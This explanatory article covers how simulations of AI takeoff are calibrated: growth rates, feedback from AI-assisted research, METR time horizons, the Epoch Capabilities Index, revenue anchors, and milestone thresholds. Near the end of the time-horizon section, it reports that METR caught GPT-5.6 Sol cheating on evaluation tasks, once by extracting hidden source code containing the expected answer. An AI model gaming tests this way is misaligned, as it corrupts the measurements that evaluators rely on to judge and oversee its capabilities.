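# Calibrating simulation models of AI takeoff: growth rates, feedback multipliers and capability scales

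## What a takeoff simulation contains and what calibration means

A takeoff simulation is a computer model of how artificial intelligence (AI) improves once AI systems do part of the research that improves them. "Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from automating part of AI research to far exceeding humans at it. Researchers use these models to estimate when AI will fully automate programming at a leading AI company, when it will fully automate AI research, and when it will reach superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The models developed from economic theories of growth and from earlier forecasts that compared the supply of computing power with estimates of what the human brain uses. Most of the models appeared on research organisations' websites rather than in journals, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario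 Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the RAND Corporation, finds that they shape expectations in research, industry and government.

Before running a simulation, the modeller must supply numbers called parameters, which include the current growth rate of AI capability, how much AI assistance speeds up research, and the level of capability that counts as a milestone. Calibration means setting these parameters so that the model's behaviour matches observed data, which is easy for some parameters and barely possible for others.

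### The feedback loop

A simulation repeats the same calculations at each small time step. An AI company (or, in some models, the whole world economy) spends money on chips and researchers. More chips provide more computation, and the researchers use part of it to run experiments and find better algorithms, so that the same chips yield a more capable system. Modellers multiply computation by algorithmic efficiency and call the product effective compute. If a company doubles its computation and its algorithms become three times as efficient, its effective compute rises sixfold.

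The modeller then needs a rule that converts effective compute into ability, such as the share of tasks AI can perform or the length of the programming job it can finish. A more capable system takes over some of the research work. The next step therefore begins with more research effort than the human staff could supply alone, which produces better algorithms sooner, and the cycle repeats. Models of the whole economy include another feedback loop, in which automated work raises output and part of the extra output pays for more chips.

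Two things slow the feedback loop. Ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out, which modellers express in an equation for research output. Experiments also need chips, which faster programming can't replace. Whether progress speeds up or fades depends on the balance between these two constraints and the growing research effort.

The run ends when capability crosses a milestone, and the result is the date of the crossing. One recurring milestone is the Automated Coder, which the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Since nobody knows the parameters exactly, modellers usually run the model thousands of times, each time drawing the parameters at random from stated distributions. This method, called Monte Carlo simulation, yields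 a spread of dates with a median.

### Exponential growth and doubling time

The simplest forecast leaves out the loop and extends a trend. A quantity grows exponentially when it grows by the same proportion in every equal stretch of time. If its starting value is x₀ and its doubling time is T, its value after a time t is

x(t) = x₀ · 2^(t/T)

and it reaches a threshold x* after

t = T · log₂(x*/x₀).

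Suppose that an AI system can complete programming tasks that take a skilled person one hour, that this length doubles every four months, and that the threshold for the milestone is 64 hours. Getting from 1 to 64 hours takes six doublings, or 24 months. If the doubling time is six months instead, the wait is 36 months. If the doubling time stays at four months but the threshold is 128 hours, the wait is 28 months. An error in the doubling time changes the whole wait proportionally, while an error of a factor of two in the threshold moves the date by only one doubling time. But the thresholds that modellers choose differ by many factors of two, so the choice of threshold can still move the date substantially.

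Some modellers specify a growth rate instead of a doubling time. If g is a continuously compounded yearly rate, the doubling time is T = ln 2 / g, or roughly 0.69/g years. With the feedback loop switched on, both numbers can change during a run, and the run may rise above or fall below the exponential curve.

### Four models

Much later work builds on Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, published in 2023 while he worked at the funder Open Philanthropy. According to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, its core is three production functions (formulas that turn inputs into output), one each for goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each takes in capital, labour, effective compute, a level of automation and a general productivity factor. The model calculates the year in which AI could perform all cognitive work, and the time since AI could perform 20% of it. The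 research organisation Epoch AI wrote the code and ran it on 10,000 sampled sets of parameters. According to its *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, the median run reached full automation in 2045, after a takeoff of 3.6 years (counting only runs that got there before 2100). Those dates are now of historical interest, since Sarma and colleagues report that newer trend data moves the central dates from compute-based models of this family from 2040 to around 2030.

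GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous) is a model of the world economy that Epoch AI released in 2025. Its inputs are the stock of chips, the returns to hardware and software research, the computation needed to automate every task, and economic quantities such as the labour force and the capital stock. An imaginary planner then divides world output between consumption, conventional capital and AI to make a representative household as well off as possible over time. The model produces paths for investment, the share of tasks that AI performs, and world output. Epoch presents these as conditional results, not its own forecasts, and warns that the model probably performs badly near and beyond full automation.

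The AI 2027 models accompanied a scenario of that name, published in April 2025, in which AI research automates itself within a few years. There are two of them, joined end to end. The timelines model, by Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, takes in the length of task that AI can complete, the rate at which that length grows, and the length needed for a "superhuman coder", a system that does any coding task the best engineer at an AI company can do, only much faster and more cheaply. It puts out a date for that system. (The authors also built a second version, which starts from a benchmark of AI research tasks and adds up the months needed to close the remaining gaps to real work.)

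The takeoff model in *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) starts where the timelines model stops. Its inputs for each later milestone are the time human researchers would need to reach it with no AI help and no growth in training compute, and a multiplier for how much AI speeds them up. The median human-only times are 4 years from superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher (with a 15% chance that the gap is zero), 19 years from there to superintelligent AI researcher, and 95 years from there to general superintelligence. The multipliers at the four milestones are 5, 25, 250 and 2,000. Dividing the human-only times by these multipliers shortens them so much that, with a superhuman coder in March 2027, the median date for superintelligence is April 2028. The 80% range runs from June 2027 to beyond 2100.

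The AI Futures Project, which includes Kokotajlo and Lifland, replaced both with the AI Futures Model in December 2025. The model's inputs are projections of the leading company's computing power and research staff, an anchor that sets how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires, and several parameters for research taste, the skill of choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results. The model calculates how much AI speeds up AI research over time, and from this the dates of an Automated Coder, of an AI that matches the best human researchers in taste, and of superintelligence. The anchor was originally the trend in task length, but the August 2026 revision added two alternatives, the speed-up that AI gives to programmers and the revenue of AI companies. The revision also states explicitly that the dates assume development goes as fast as is technically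 feasible, so a delay caused by government restrictions would not be evidence against them.

### Measured, estimated and judged inputs

The inputs to all these models fall into three kinds, and Lifland and Jurkovic's published parameter table contains all three.

Their starting point is a measurement by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then a recent Anthropic model, succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take skilled people 15 minutes, so its 80% time horizon is 15 minutes. GATE has similar inputs. To calculate how much computation a dollar buys, Epoch AI divides the yearly output of an H100, a widely used AI chip, by its price of about $40,000. Measurements can be wrong, and a different set of tasks would have given a different horizon, but other researchers can repeat the measurements.

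An estimated input is calculated from many observations. For the return to hardware research, Epoch AI follows Davidson, who used data on graphics chips from 2006 to 2022 and divided the growth rate of computation per dollar by the growth rate of cumulative research spending. The median result was 5.2. The doubling time in the AI 2027 timelines model combines estimates with opinion. METR's data gave about 7 months for 2019–2025 and 3.5 months from 2024 onward (on few data points), and a separate programming benchmark gave 2.5 months. Lifland and Jurkovic used their own judgment to weigh these trends and chose 4.5 months, with an 80% range from 2.5 to 9.

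The time horizon that a superhuman coder needs has to be set by judgment, since no such system exists to measure. Lifland put it at 10 years of human work, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years, and Jurkovic put it at a month and a half. Under simple exponential growth, this difference moves the forecast by more than two years. If the horizon starts at 15 minutes in March 2025 and doubles every 4.5 months, it takes ten doublings, or 45 months, to reach a month and a half (250 hours, taking a working year as 2,000 hours). That gives a date at the end of 2028. Reaching ten years takes a little over sixteen doublings, which gives spring 2031. In the published simulations both men still arrived at a median of 2027, because the full model also includes AI speeding up its own research and, in many runs, horizon growth that accelerates even without that speedup.

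GATE depends on judgement just as heavily. Epoch AI assumes that AI could perform every task once training uses 10^36.5 operations, a figure from a 2020 report that reasoned from the human brain and from evolution. It allows a range from 10^33 to 10^41, a factor of a hundred million. It also assumes that algorithms can improve by at most another factor of 10,000, and considers limits from 100 to a trillion. Epoch lists the training requirement among the parameters that most affect the results, so in GATE, at least, measuring chip prices carefully does little to narrow the range of results.

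### Calibration, estimation and validation

Statistical estimation, calibration and validation all compare a model with data, and readers easily run them together.

In statistical estimation, a researcher has more observations than unknowns. For example, they can plot the logarithm of a dozen AI systems' time horizons against release date, fit a straight line, and calculate the doubling time from its slope. The points do not lie exactly on the line, and the researcher can use their scatter to judge how uncertain the slope is and whether a straight line was a sensible choice.

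In calibration, the modeller adjusts parameters until the model reproduces chosen facts, often with just as many facts as free parameters. GATE's equation for chip research includes a scaling constant that serves only to make simulated growth match observed growth. Epoch AI sets this constant so that hardware efficiency grows by 27.5% a year at the start of 2025, a doubling time of about two and a half years. The fit is perfect because one condition determines one constant. This is no evidence that the equation is right, since a wrong equation with a free constant would match the same growth rate equally well.

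The conversion between a growth rate and a doubling time depends on how often growth compounds. The hardware figure converts correctly if growth compounds continuously. For software, Epoch's documentation pairs a growth rate of 70% a year with a doubling every 16 months, which is correct only if growth compounds once a year. GATE's growth equation compounds continuously, so 70% a year means a doubling in about 12 months.

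A model calibrated to match one data series can still fail to match others. For example, GATE's planner invests optimally from the start, so the model's initial investment levels can differ widely from those in the real economy, as Epoch acknowledges.

The facts that a modeller calibrates to may themselves be uncertain. One part of the AI Futures Model converts AI capability into a speed-up for programmers and, according to the AI Futures Project, has three adjustable quantities. Today's speed-up fixes one of them. Another describes how the difficulty of coding tasks is spread out. The third is the capability at which AI alone can do the full range of coding work, which the team sets in the newest version using the current growth rate of the speed-up. This is ordinary calibration, but it makes the model exactly match a figure for today's speed-up that is partly a guess. Kokotajlo's figure,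 a factor of two, is his own reading of evidence that ranges from 1.04 in a METR study to 4 in a survey of Anthropic's staff.

Validation compares a model's output with data not used to set it up. Since most of the milestones lie in the future, modellers can so far test only what a model predicts for the period leading up to them. The AI Futures Project has done this for its AI 2027 scenario and finds that events are moving at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's pace, depending on the choice of indicators and averaging method. The scenario could have failed this test badly, but the test mainly covers the early period, before AI does most of the research, and the AI Futures Project was grading its own work. Sarma and colleagues conclude that the field lacks both resolved forecasts and independent validation of its influential models.

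The AI Futures Model, published in December 2025, grounds only some of its parameter values in empirical data. It describes the rest as "intuitive guesses" and invites readers who disagree to enter their own. In the same month, Lifland and Jurkovic added a disclaimer to their older forecast, saying that it relied substantially on intuitive judgment because there is not enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively. Kokotajlo and Lifland added a nearly identical disclaimer to theirs. Leaving out the uncertain parameters would not have removed the guesswork, because a forecaster who extends a trend is guessing that the trend will continue unchanged. The important questions are which parameters better data could settle and how much a forecast date depends on the others.

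## Capability scales and the growth rates measured on them

There is more data on the current growth rate of AI capability than on almost any other number in a takeoff model. But capability has no natural unit, so the modeller has to choose a scale before measuring its growth. The modeller usually has to place the milestone on the same scale, by deciding which level corresponds to an AI that could replace a company's programmers. Even a scale that measures growth well can be poorly suited to this.

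Simulations such as the AI Futures Model measure progress in effective compute. Nobody knows how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires, so the model estimates it using a scale that outsiders can observe. The estimate comes from fitting a curve that relates the scale to effective compute, deciding which level on the scale would amount to an Automated Coder, and reading the corresponding effective compute off the curve. The scale can be METR's time horizon, company revenue or uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers' work.

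### How METR measures a time horizon

A time horizon measures an AI system's ability by the length of task it can complete, where length means the time a skilled person would need. METR describes its procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page it updates with new results. METR hires professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times on each task as that task's length. Where it has no reliable human time, it generally uses an expert's estimate. Each AI system then attempts every task several times, and METR scores each attempt as a success or a failure.

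Success becomes rarer as tasks get longer. METR describes the decline with a logistic curve, an S-shaped function that falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the probability that the system succeeds at a task of length t. At t = h the probability is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls off around it. METR chooses the h and β that make the observed results most probable for each system separately. In an analysis from March 2026, METR gives less weight to each task that belongs to a large family of similar tasks, so that one family cannot dominate the result. In the same analysis, METR computes a confidence interval by repeatedly resampling families, tasks and attempts and refitting the curve each time.

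The same curve yields the horizon at any other success rate. For 80% it is

h₈₀ = h · (1/4)^(1/β)

The 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon if β is 1, and a tenth if β is 0.6. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, is close to the second case, with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of little more than one hour. If a forecaster gives a time horizon without the success rate, the figure is therefore ambiguous by a factor of ten.

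The horizon measures tasks by how long they take a person, though people often confuse it with the length of time an AI system can work on its own. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would. A system with a 50% horizon of two hours may reliably succeed at some two-hour tasks and reliably fail at others. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes on METR's first set of tasks. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

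The human times also come from people who have never seen the project. METR compares its two-hour tasks to two hours of work by a new hire or freelancer, and an employee who knows the code might need much less. The tasks are self-contained and a program can check whether they were done successfully, whereas much real work depends on earlier conversations and other people's judgement. METR found similar exponential trends in other domains, but with horizons of different lengths, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. In a note METR published in January 2026, one of the method's main developers wrote that many people overstate the precision of the measurements and draw conclusions that the evidence doesn't fully support.

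### The doubling time depends on the window

METR obtains the doubling time by applying the straight-line fit described earlier to the leading systems. This requires choosing where to start the line.

METR (2026) published results for several starting points in January, when it enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228.

| Systems included | Doubling time, earlier task set | Doubling time, January 2026 task set | Growth per year at the newer figure |
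|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The horizon grows by a factor of 3.6 or 17 each year, depending on the window. The growth rate since 2019 is the same for both sets of tasks partly because METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, the oldest systems, but combined their old values with the new ones.

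One argument for using a recent window is that training methods have changed. Epoch AI dates an acceleration in METR's series to October 2024 and notes that it roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and a stronger emphasis on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the success or failure of its attempts. If those methods remain in use, data on GPT-2 are a poor guide to the next few years. However, a shorter window contains fewer systems. METR gives a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time since 2023, but no interval for the period since 2024. Part of the recent speed may also come from companies moving computing power into reinforcement learning, which they can do only until it takes up most of the budget. In that case, the 89-day doubling time would reflect a temporary speed-up.

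The recent growth rate has changed while forecasters were using it. In August 2025, Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the horizon's doubling time at 135 days for that year, 185 days for 2024 and about 210 days historically. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes choosing between the recent and long-run rates in early 2026. The leading system then had a horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her median to 24 hours because recent growth looked faster. Weeks later, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which had come out two and a half months after the previous leader.

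Going from five hours to 12 in two and a half months is a doubling every two months. But the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so most of that increase could be noise, and Cotra does not take the figure literally. The longer trends barely changed with later data. Poleg reports doubling times of about 188 days for the whole period and 129 days since 2023, based on METR's results file with data up to April 2026.

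The measured growth rate also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR enlarged its task set, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Lower estimates for earlier models and higher ones for later models made the trend line steeper, so the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR considers the newer set an improvement but acknowledges that it probably measures a slightly different trend, because there were no strict rules for which tasks to include.

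### Where the horizon measurements break down

The task set has too few long tasks to measure the leading systems well. The January set contains 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of them. No task is longer than 30 hours. When a system succeeds at most of the tasks it attempts, few results constrain the estimate of its 50% point, so the estimate depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

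In March 2026, METR corrected its fitting procedure, which had penalized steep curves and so made every curve slightly too shallow. For strong systems, a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent systems by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on earlier ones. The values in the January release predate this correction.

In METR's analysis, Opus 4.6 occasionally failed at very easy tasks, where a steep logistic curve predicts almost certain success. The fit can account for such failures only by flattening the whole curve. When METR replaced all results on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better than the real one, and the 80% horizon almost doubled. Across about ten alternative curves, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about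 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of two.

A few tasks can also change a model's measured time horizon. Leaving out the tasks that METR has made public lowers the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 to 7 hours and 11 minutes, mostly because this removes a few machine learning problems on which it scored highly. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. The essay *How to game the METR plot* similarly criticizes the original task set for having only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range in which the leading systems advanced during 2025.

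The human times are uncertain as well. METR calculates that 80% of its expert estimates lie within a factor of four of the true length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how this uncertainty affects the final results. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. If all human times are too long by the same factor, so are all horizons, and the slope on a logarithmic plot stays the same. An error that grows with task length would change the slope, and ErnestScribbler could not rule one out, since METR may have assigned its stronger people to the harder tasks.

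The measured growth rate is more reliable than the measured capability level, at least within a given time window and set of tasks. But a milestone is defined as a level, so errors in the level still shift its predicted date. An error of a factor of 2.3 shifts it by 1.2 doubling times.

Equal multiples of a time horizon may not represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a human needs. He found that difficulty hardly changes between two and 30 minutes but rises almost linearly elsewhere. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading systems crossed the easier range between GPT-4, with a time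 horizon of 3.5 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with one of an hour. Some of the rapid growth since 2023 may therefore reflect the scale, and a forecaster who extends that growth to tasks of months or years would be too optimistic.

METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and caught it cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one case the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gives a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours (interval 5 to 40). Discarding the affected attempts gives 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400), and counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. The lowest and highest values are over four and a half doublings apart, which is more than a year of progress at the 89-day rate. METR regards none of the three as a robust measurement. It instead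 judged the model's ability from the long-term trend and from other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, was METR's next update, published on 20 November 2026. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. It reports that some capabilities still follow an exponential trend, but the models do worse where success depends on judgement. For example, METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

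Longer tasks address the worst gap in the old set, but they also create the problem METR had in January, when a new set of tasks lowered the horizon estimates for old systems and raised them for recent ones. Before a modeller can add horizons from the new tasks to the old series, someone has to test the older systems on the new tasks, or at least enough of those systems to see how far the two series differ.

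### The Epoch Capabilities Index and effective compute

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score for each AI system. Its statistical model estimates how capable each system is and how difficult each benchmark is, so Epoch AI can compare systems tested on different benchmarks. Comparisons over long periods require this because old benchmarks become too easy and early systems score close to zero on new ones.

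A point on the index has no everyday meaning. Only differences between scores are meaningful, so a system at 160 is not "twice as capable" as one at 80. Steady growth in points corresponds to exponential growth on a scale such as the time horizon. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports a rule of thumb that about five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives Epoch's figure for the growth rate as 14 points a year since late 2024. Together, these figures imply that the horizon doubles every four months or slightly more, close to METR's figure since 2023. This is a useful check on the arithmetic but weak confirmation of the trend, because the rule of thumb comes from systems that METR had already measured.

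The index has its own margins of error. Epoch's estimate for Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from November 2025, is 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. At 14 points a year, that interval spans about half a year of progress. The growth rate here also depends on the period measured. Epoch finds that the leading score began to grow 90% faster in April 2024, whereas METR's series shows a 40% acceleration half a year later.

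AI companies also keep their own indices, which include results from unreleased systems. OpenAI's internal version of the ECI has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the same Russian report. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), citing METR's examination of Anthropic, reports that the company's index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR warned that the index could exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks whose results are easy to check, and that growth in the comparison period may have been unusually slow.

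Naam adds that much of Anthropic's publicly visible acceleration came from catching up with its competitors. A company that starts behind can improve faster than the frontier for a while, so a modeller who combines that company's growth rate with the frontier's starting level will forecast dates that are too early. Outsiders can do little to examine Anthropic's internal figures. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

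Effective compute is the most convenient scale for the simulation because it connects directly to what a company buys and what its researchers discover. Researchers can count chips and training runs, at least roughly, but the gain from better algorithms is harder to measure. A new algorithm is three times as efficient if it reaches the same capability with a third of the training computation, and judging whether the capability is the same requires a benchmark or an index. Effective compute thus depends on one of the other scales, and estimates of algorithmic efficiency differ widely.

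The August 2026 revision of the AI Futures Model makes this dependence explicit with the equation

ECI = a + b · log₁₀(effective compute)

It sets the constants a and b so that today's effective compute corresponds to a score of 161 and today's growth to 15 points a year. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, b is 15, and a milestone 30 points above the present level requires 100 times today's effective compute. If it grows thirtyfold a year, b is about 10, and the same milestone requires 900 times as much. The wait is two years in both cases, because an error in the assumed growth of effective compute cancels out with the resulting error in b. The errors no longer cancel when computing power or research speed departs from its trend, as both do in a takeoff simulation.

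The project's website now displays the ECI by default instead of effective compute. One stated reason is growing doubt that training compute, as a single number, determines capability.

### Revenue

Revenue measures what customers will pay for AI. Unlike a benchmark score, it isn't capped by the hardest task in a test, and a system can't raise it by finding the answer key. In its early 2026 update, the AI Futures Project noted that Anthropic's annualised revenue had continued to grow tenfold each year, into the range of $10 billion. Claude Code, the company's programming agent, had reached more than $2.5 billion nine months after its release.

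The August revision of the model fits an exponential function relating the ECI to the leading AI developer's revenue. So far, revenue has risen tenfold for every 15 ECI points, which at 15 points a year means tenfold annual growth. The modellers do not expect that to last and use median growth rates of five- to sevenfold a year. These lower rates moderately lengthen the time to another tenfold increase, from 12 months to 14 months at sevenfold growth or 17 months at fivefold growth.

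But revenue depends on much besides capability. A company can earn more by using more of its chips to serve customers and fewer for research, or by raising its margins. The modellers acknowledge that their function leaves out both, and that revenue might not be an exponential function of the ECI even if both stayed constant. They try to make up for this in their choice of parameters.

They are also unsure of the milestone, since they have to guess, with no historical example, how much the leading company would be earning when it first has an Automated Coder. A company might use such a system internally for months before selling access to it, or it might earn enormous sums from AI that can assist a programmer but not replace one. They consider the corresponding level of uplift much clearer, which is one reason they give uplift the most weight.

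### Declaring a level to be a milestone

Of the AI 2027 forecasters, Jurkovic required an 80% horizon of a month and a half, and Lifland required one of ten years. In working hours, these differ by a factor of 80, or 6.3 doublings, which would take a year and a half at the 89-day doubling time and 3.4 years at the 196-day doubling time.

The time horizon required for an Automated Coder may be low because programmers rarely work on one indivisible problem for years. If AI can reliably complete pieces of work that take a month, a company can divide larger projects into such pieces, and longer horizons add little. The requirement may instead be high because METR's tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, so a system that can do a month of such work may manage much less in a large, poorly documented codebase. A high requirement also allows for the 20% of tasks that fail. Neither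 argument gives a specific figure, and in the August 2026 revision the modellers acknowledge that it is unclear whether any finite horizon on METR's tasks would correspond to an Automated Coder.

Kokotajlo lowered such a threshold in April 2026. He cut his median requirement from an 80% horizon of three years to one year, citing how impressive Opus 4.6 was. In the same update he shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to four, partly because Opus 4.6 and other new systems had continued the faster trend. The two changes are less independent than they look, because Opus 4.6 was both a data point for the trend and a reason to lower the threshold. This isn't necessarily a mistake, since experience with a system can show how useful a given horizon is in practice.

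If the doubling time stays constant, cutting the requirement to a third removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new rate. One working year is almost 11 doublings from an 80% horizon of little more than an hour, so shortening each doubling by a month and a half saves about 16 months. The dates respond differently in the full model because it allows horizon growth to accelerate. These April values are not the AI Futures Project's latest, because it issued another timelines update after METR's November report on Anthropic, according to Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*.

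Data from inside AI companies now allow a rough comparison between benchmark tasks and real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its coding agents complete research tasks by themselves. Between March and October 2026, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The 50% horizon on this work was therefore probably around two or three hours in October, far below the 12 hours that Opus 4.6 had reached on METR's tasks in February. Naam calculates 80% horizons of about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an adjustment in the agents' favour, and nine minutes for Google. By his comparison, the horizons predicted from ECI scores are 33 and 41 times as long.

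These figures are rougher than METR's. The task lengths are estimates, and OpenAI warns that its employees may have changed which tasks they give to agents as the models improved, so the series does not measure performance on a fixed set of tasks. Even so, the gap is large. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which take 15 months at a doubling time of 89 days and 2.7 years at 196 days. If the gap stayed constant, a modeller could raise the threshold by that factor. But Naam argues that it is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts. If he is right, the horizon also grows faster on METR's tasks than on real work, and no fixed threshold can correct for that.

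### A worked example

The following calculation shows how the window and the threshold combine, starting from the 12-hour horizon of Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and assuming that growth continues at a constant rate. With a working year of 2,000 hours, the formula from the introduction to exponential growth gives log₂(2,000/12) = 7.4 doublings to reach a horizon of one working year and log₂(20,000/12) = 10.7 doublings to reach ten working years.

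| Horizon required | Doublings | Wait at 89 days per doubling | Wait at 131 days | Wait at 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One working year | 7.4 | 1.8 years | 2.6 years | 4.0 years |
| Ten working years | 10.7 | 2.6 years | 3.8 years | 5.8 years |

The dates range from late 2027 to late 2031, and every combination uses the same published measurements. With a threshold of one year, using the longest window instead of the most recent one delays the date by 2.2 years. Raising the threshold tenfold delays it by 0.8 years at the fastest rate and 1.8 years at the slowest. The choice of window therefore matters more in this example than a tenfold disagreement about the threshold, although the AI 2027 forecasters disagreed about the threshold by a factor of 80.

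The starting point adds further uncertainty. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Starting from the low end, a one-year horizon would be 2.1 years away if the horizon doubles every 89 days, and 4.6 years away if it doubles every 196 days. Starting from the high end, the waits would be 1.2 and 2.6 years.

This illustrative example uses 50% horizons, whereas the forecasters quoted above state their requirements at 80%. METR finds that the two horizons have grown at very similar rates, so the same doubling times can be used for a rough conversion. The 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 is about a tenth of its 50% horizon, so reaching a given task length at 80% success takes 3.3 more doublings than at 50%. A requirement of one working year at 80% would therefore take 2.6 years to meet at the fast rate and 5.8 years at the slow rate, the same as a requirement of ten working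 years at 50%.

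## The shape of the growth curve

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population data. The curve reaches infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. That date has passed, and the prediction failed because population growth slowed in the decades after the paper. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, recount the episode because hyperbolic growth has returned as a hypothesis, this time about AI research that AI itself speeds up.

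A forecaster who extends a trend in AI capability has to choose the shape of the curve. If the doubling time stays constant, the forecaster can estimate when AI will reach a given capability level by counting doublings. If each doubling takes less time than the one before, the same starting point and current growth rate give a much earlier date. Past data may not be enough to choose between the curves, because they can agree closely over the measured years and differ enormously soon afterwards.

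### Exponential, superexponential and hyperbolic curves

One equation covers most of the curves in this debate:

dx/dt = c · x^(1+ε)

Here x is the growing quantity, c sets the speed, and ε determines how strongly the growth rate rises with the level already reached. If ε is zero, growth is exponential. If ε is positive, growth is superexponential and x becomes infinite after a time

T* = 1 / (ε · c · x₀^ε)

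where x₀ is the starting value. Von Foerster's hyperbola is the case ε = 1. Each time the population doubles, its growth rate doubles too, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first doubling takes 100 years, the second takes 50 and the third 25, and however many follow, the total never exceeds 200 years.

Superexponential growth need not reach infinity. In a variant that Li and colleagues analyse, an improvement speeds up research only after a fixed delay, such as the months a company needs to train and deploy a new system. However short the delay, capability stays finite at every date. It still grows far faster than an exponential. With a three-month delay and the paper's illustrative values, the logarithm of capability doubles about every six months. Researchers who use the equation without a delay treat the infinity as the point where it breaks down. Just before that point,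 the curve passes all remaining milestones, however high, in quick succession.

### The AI 2027 curve

The simpler of the two AI 2027 timelines models extends METR's 80% time horizon from 15 minutes in March 2025. The first doubling takes 4.5 months. Growth can then be exponential; superexponential, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before; or subexponential, with each doubling taking longer than the one before. Lifland gave these shapes probabilities of 45%, 45% and 10%, and Jurkovic gave them 50%, 40% and 10%.

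They described this rule in words and gave no equation for the curve. A pseudonymous computational physicist, titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, derived one in June 2025. Let T₀ be the length of the first doubling and α the shortening, here 0.1. The doublings take T₀, then T₀(1 − α), then T₀(1 − α)², and so on. This is a geometric series, and the first n doublings together take

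t = T₀ · (1 − (1 − α)ⁿ) / α

Solving for n gives the number of doublings completed by time t:

n = ln(1 − αt/T₀) / ln(1 − α)

The horizon after n doublings is H₀ · 2ⁿ, where H₀ is the starting horizon, so

H(t) = H₀ · (1 − αt/T₀)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − α))

With the AI 2027 values and t in months, the horizon is 15 minutes multiplied by (1 − t/45)^(−6.58). Because the exponent is negative, the horizon grows without limit as t approaches T₀/α, which is 45 months after the start, or December 2028. After that date the formula gives no meaningful horizon. When titotal entered the year 2030, the result was a complex number with a negative real part. If α is 50%, the exponent is −1 and the formula becomes von Foerster's hyperbola.

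The table below applies the formula to the thresholds that Jurkovic (a month and a half, or ten doublings) and Lifland (ten years, or 16.3 doublings) set for a superhuman coder. The figures leave out any speed-up from AI doing AI research.

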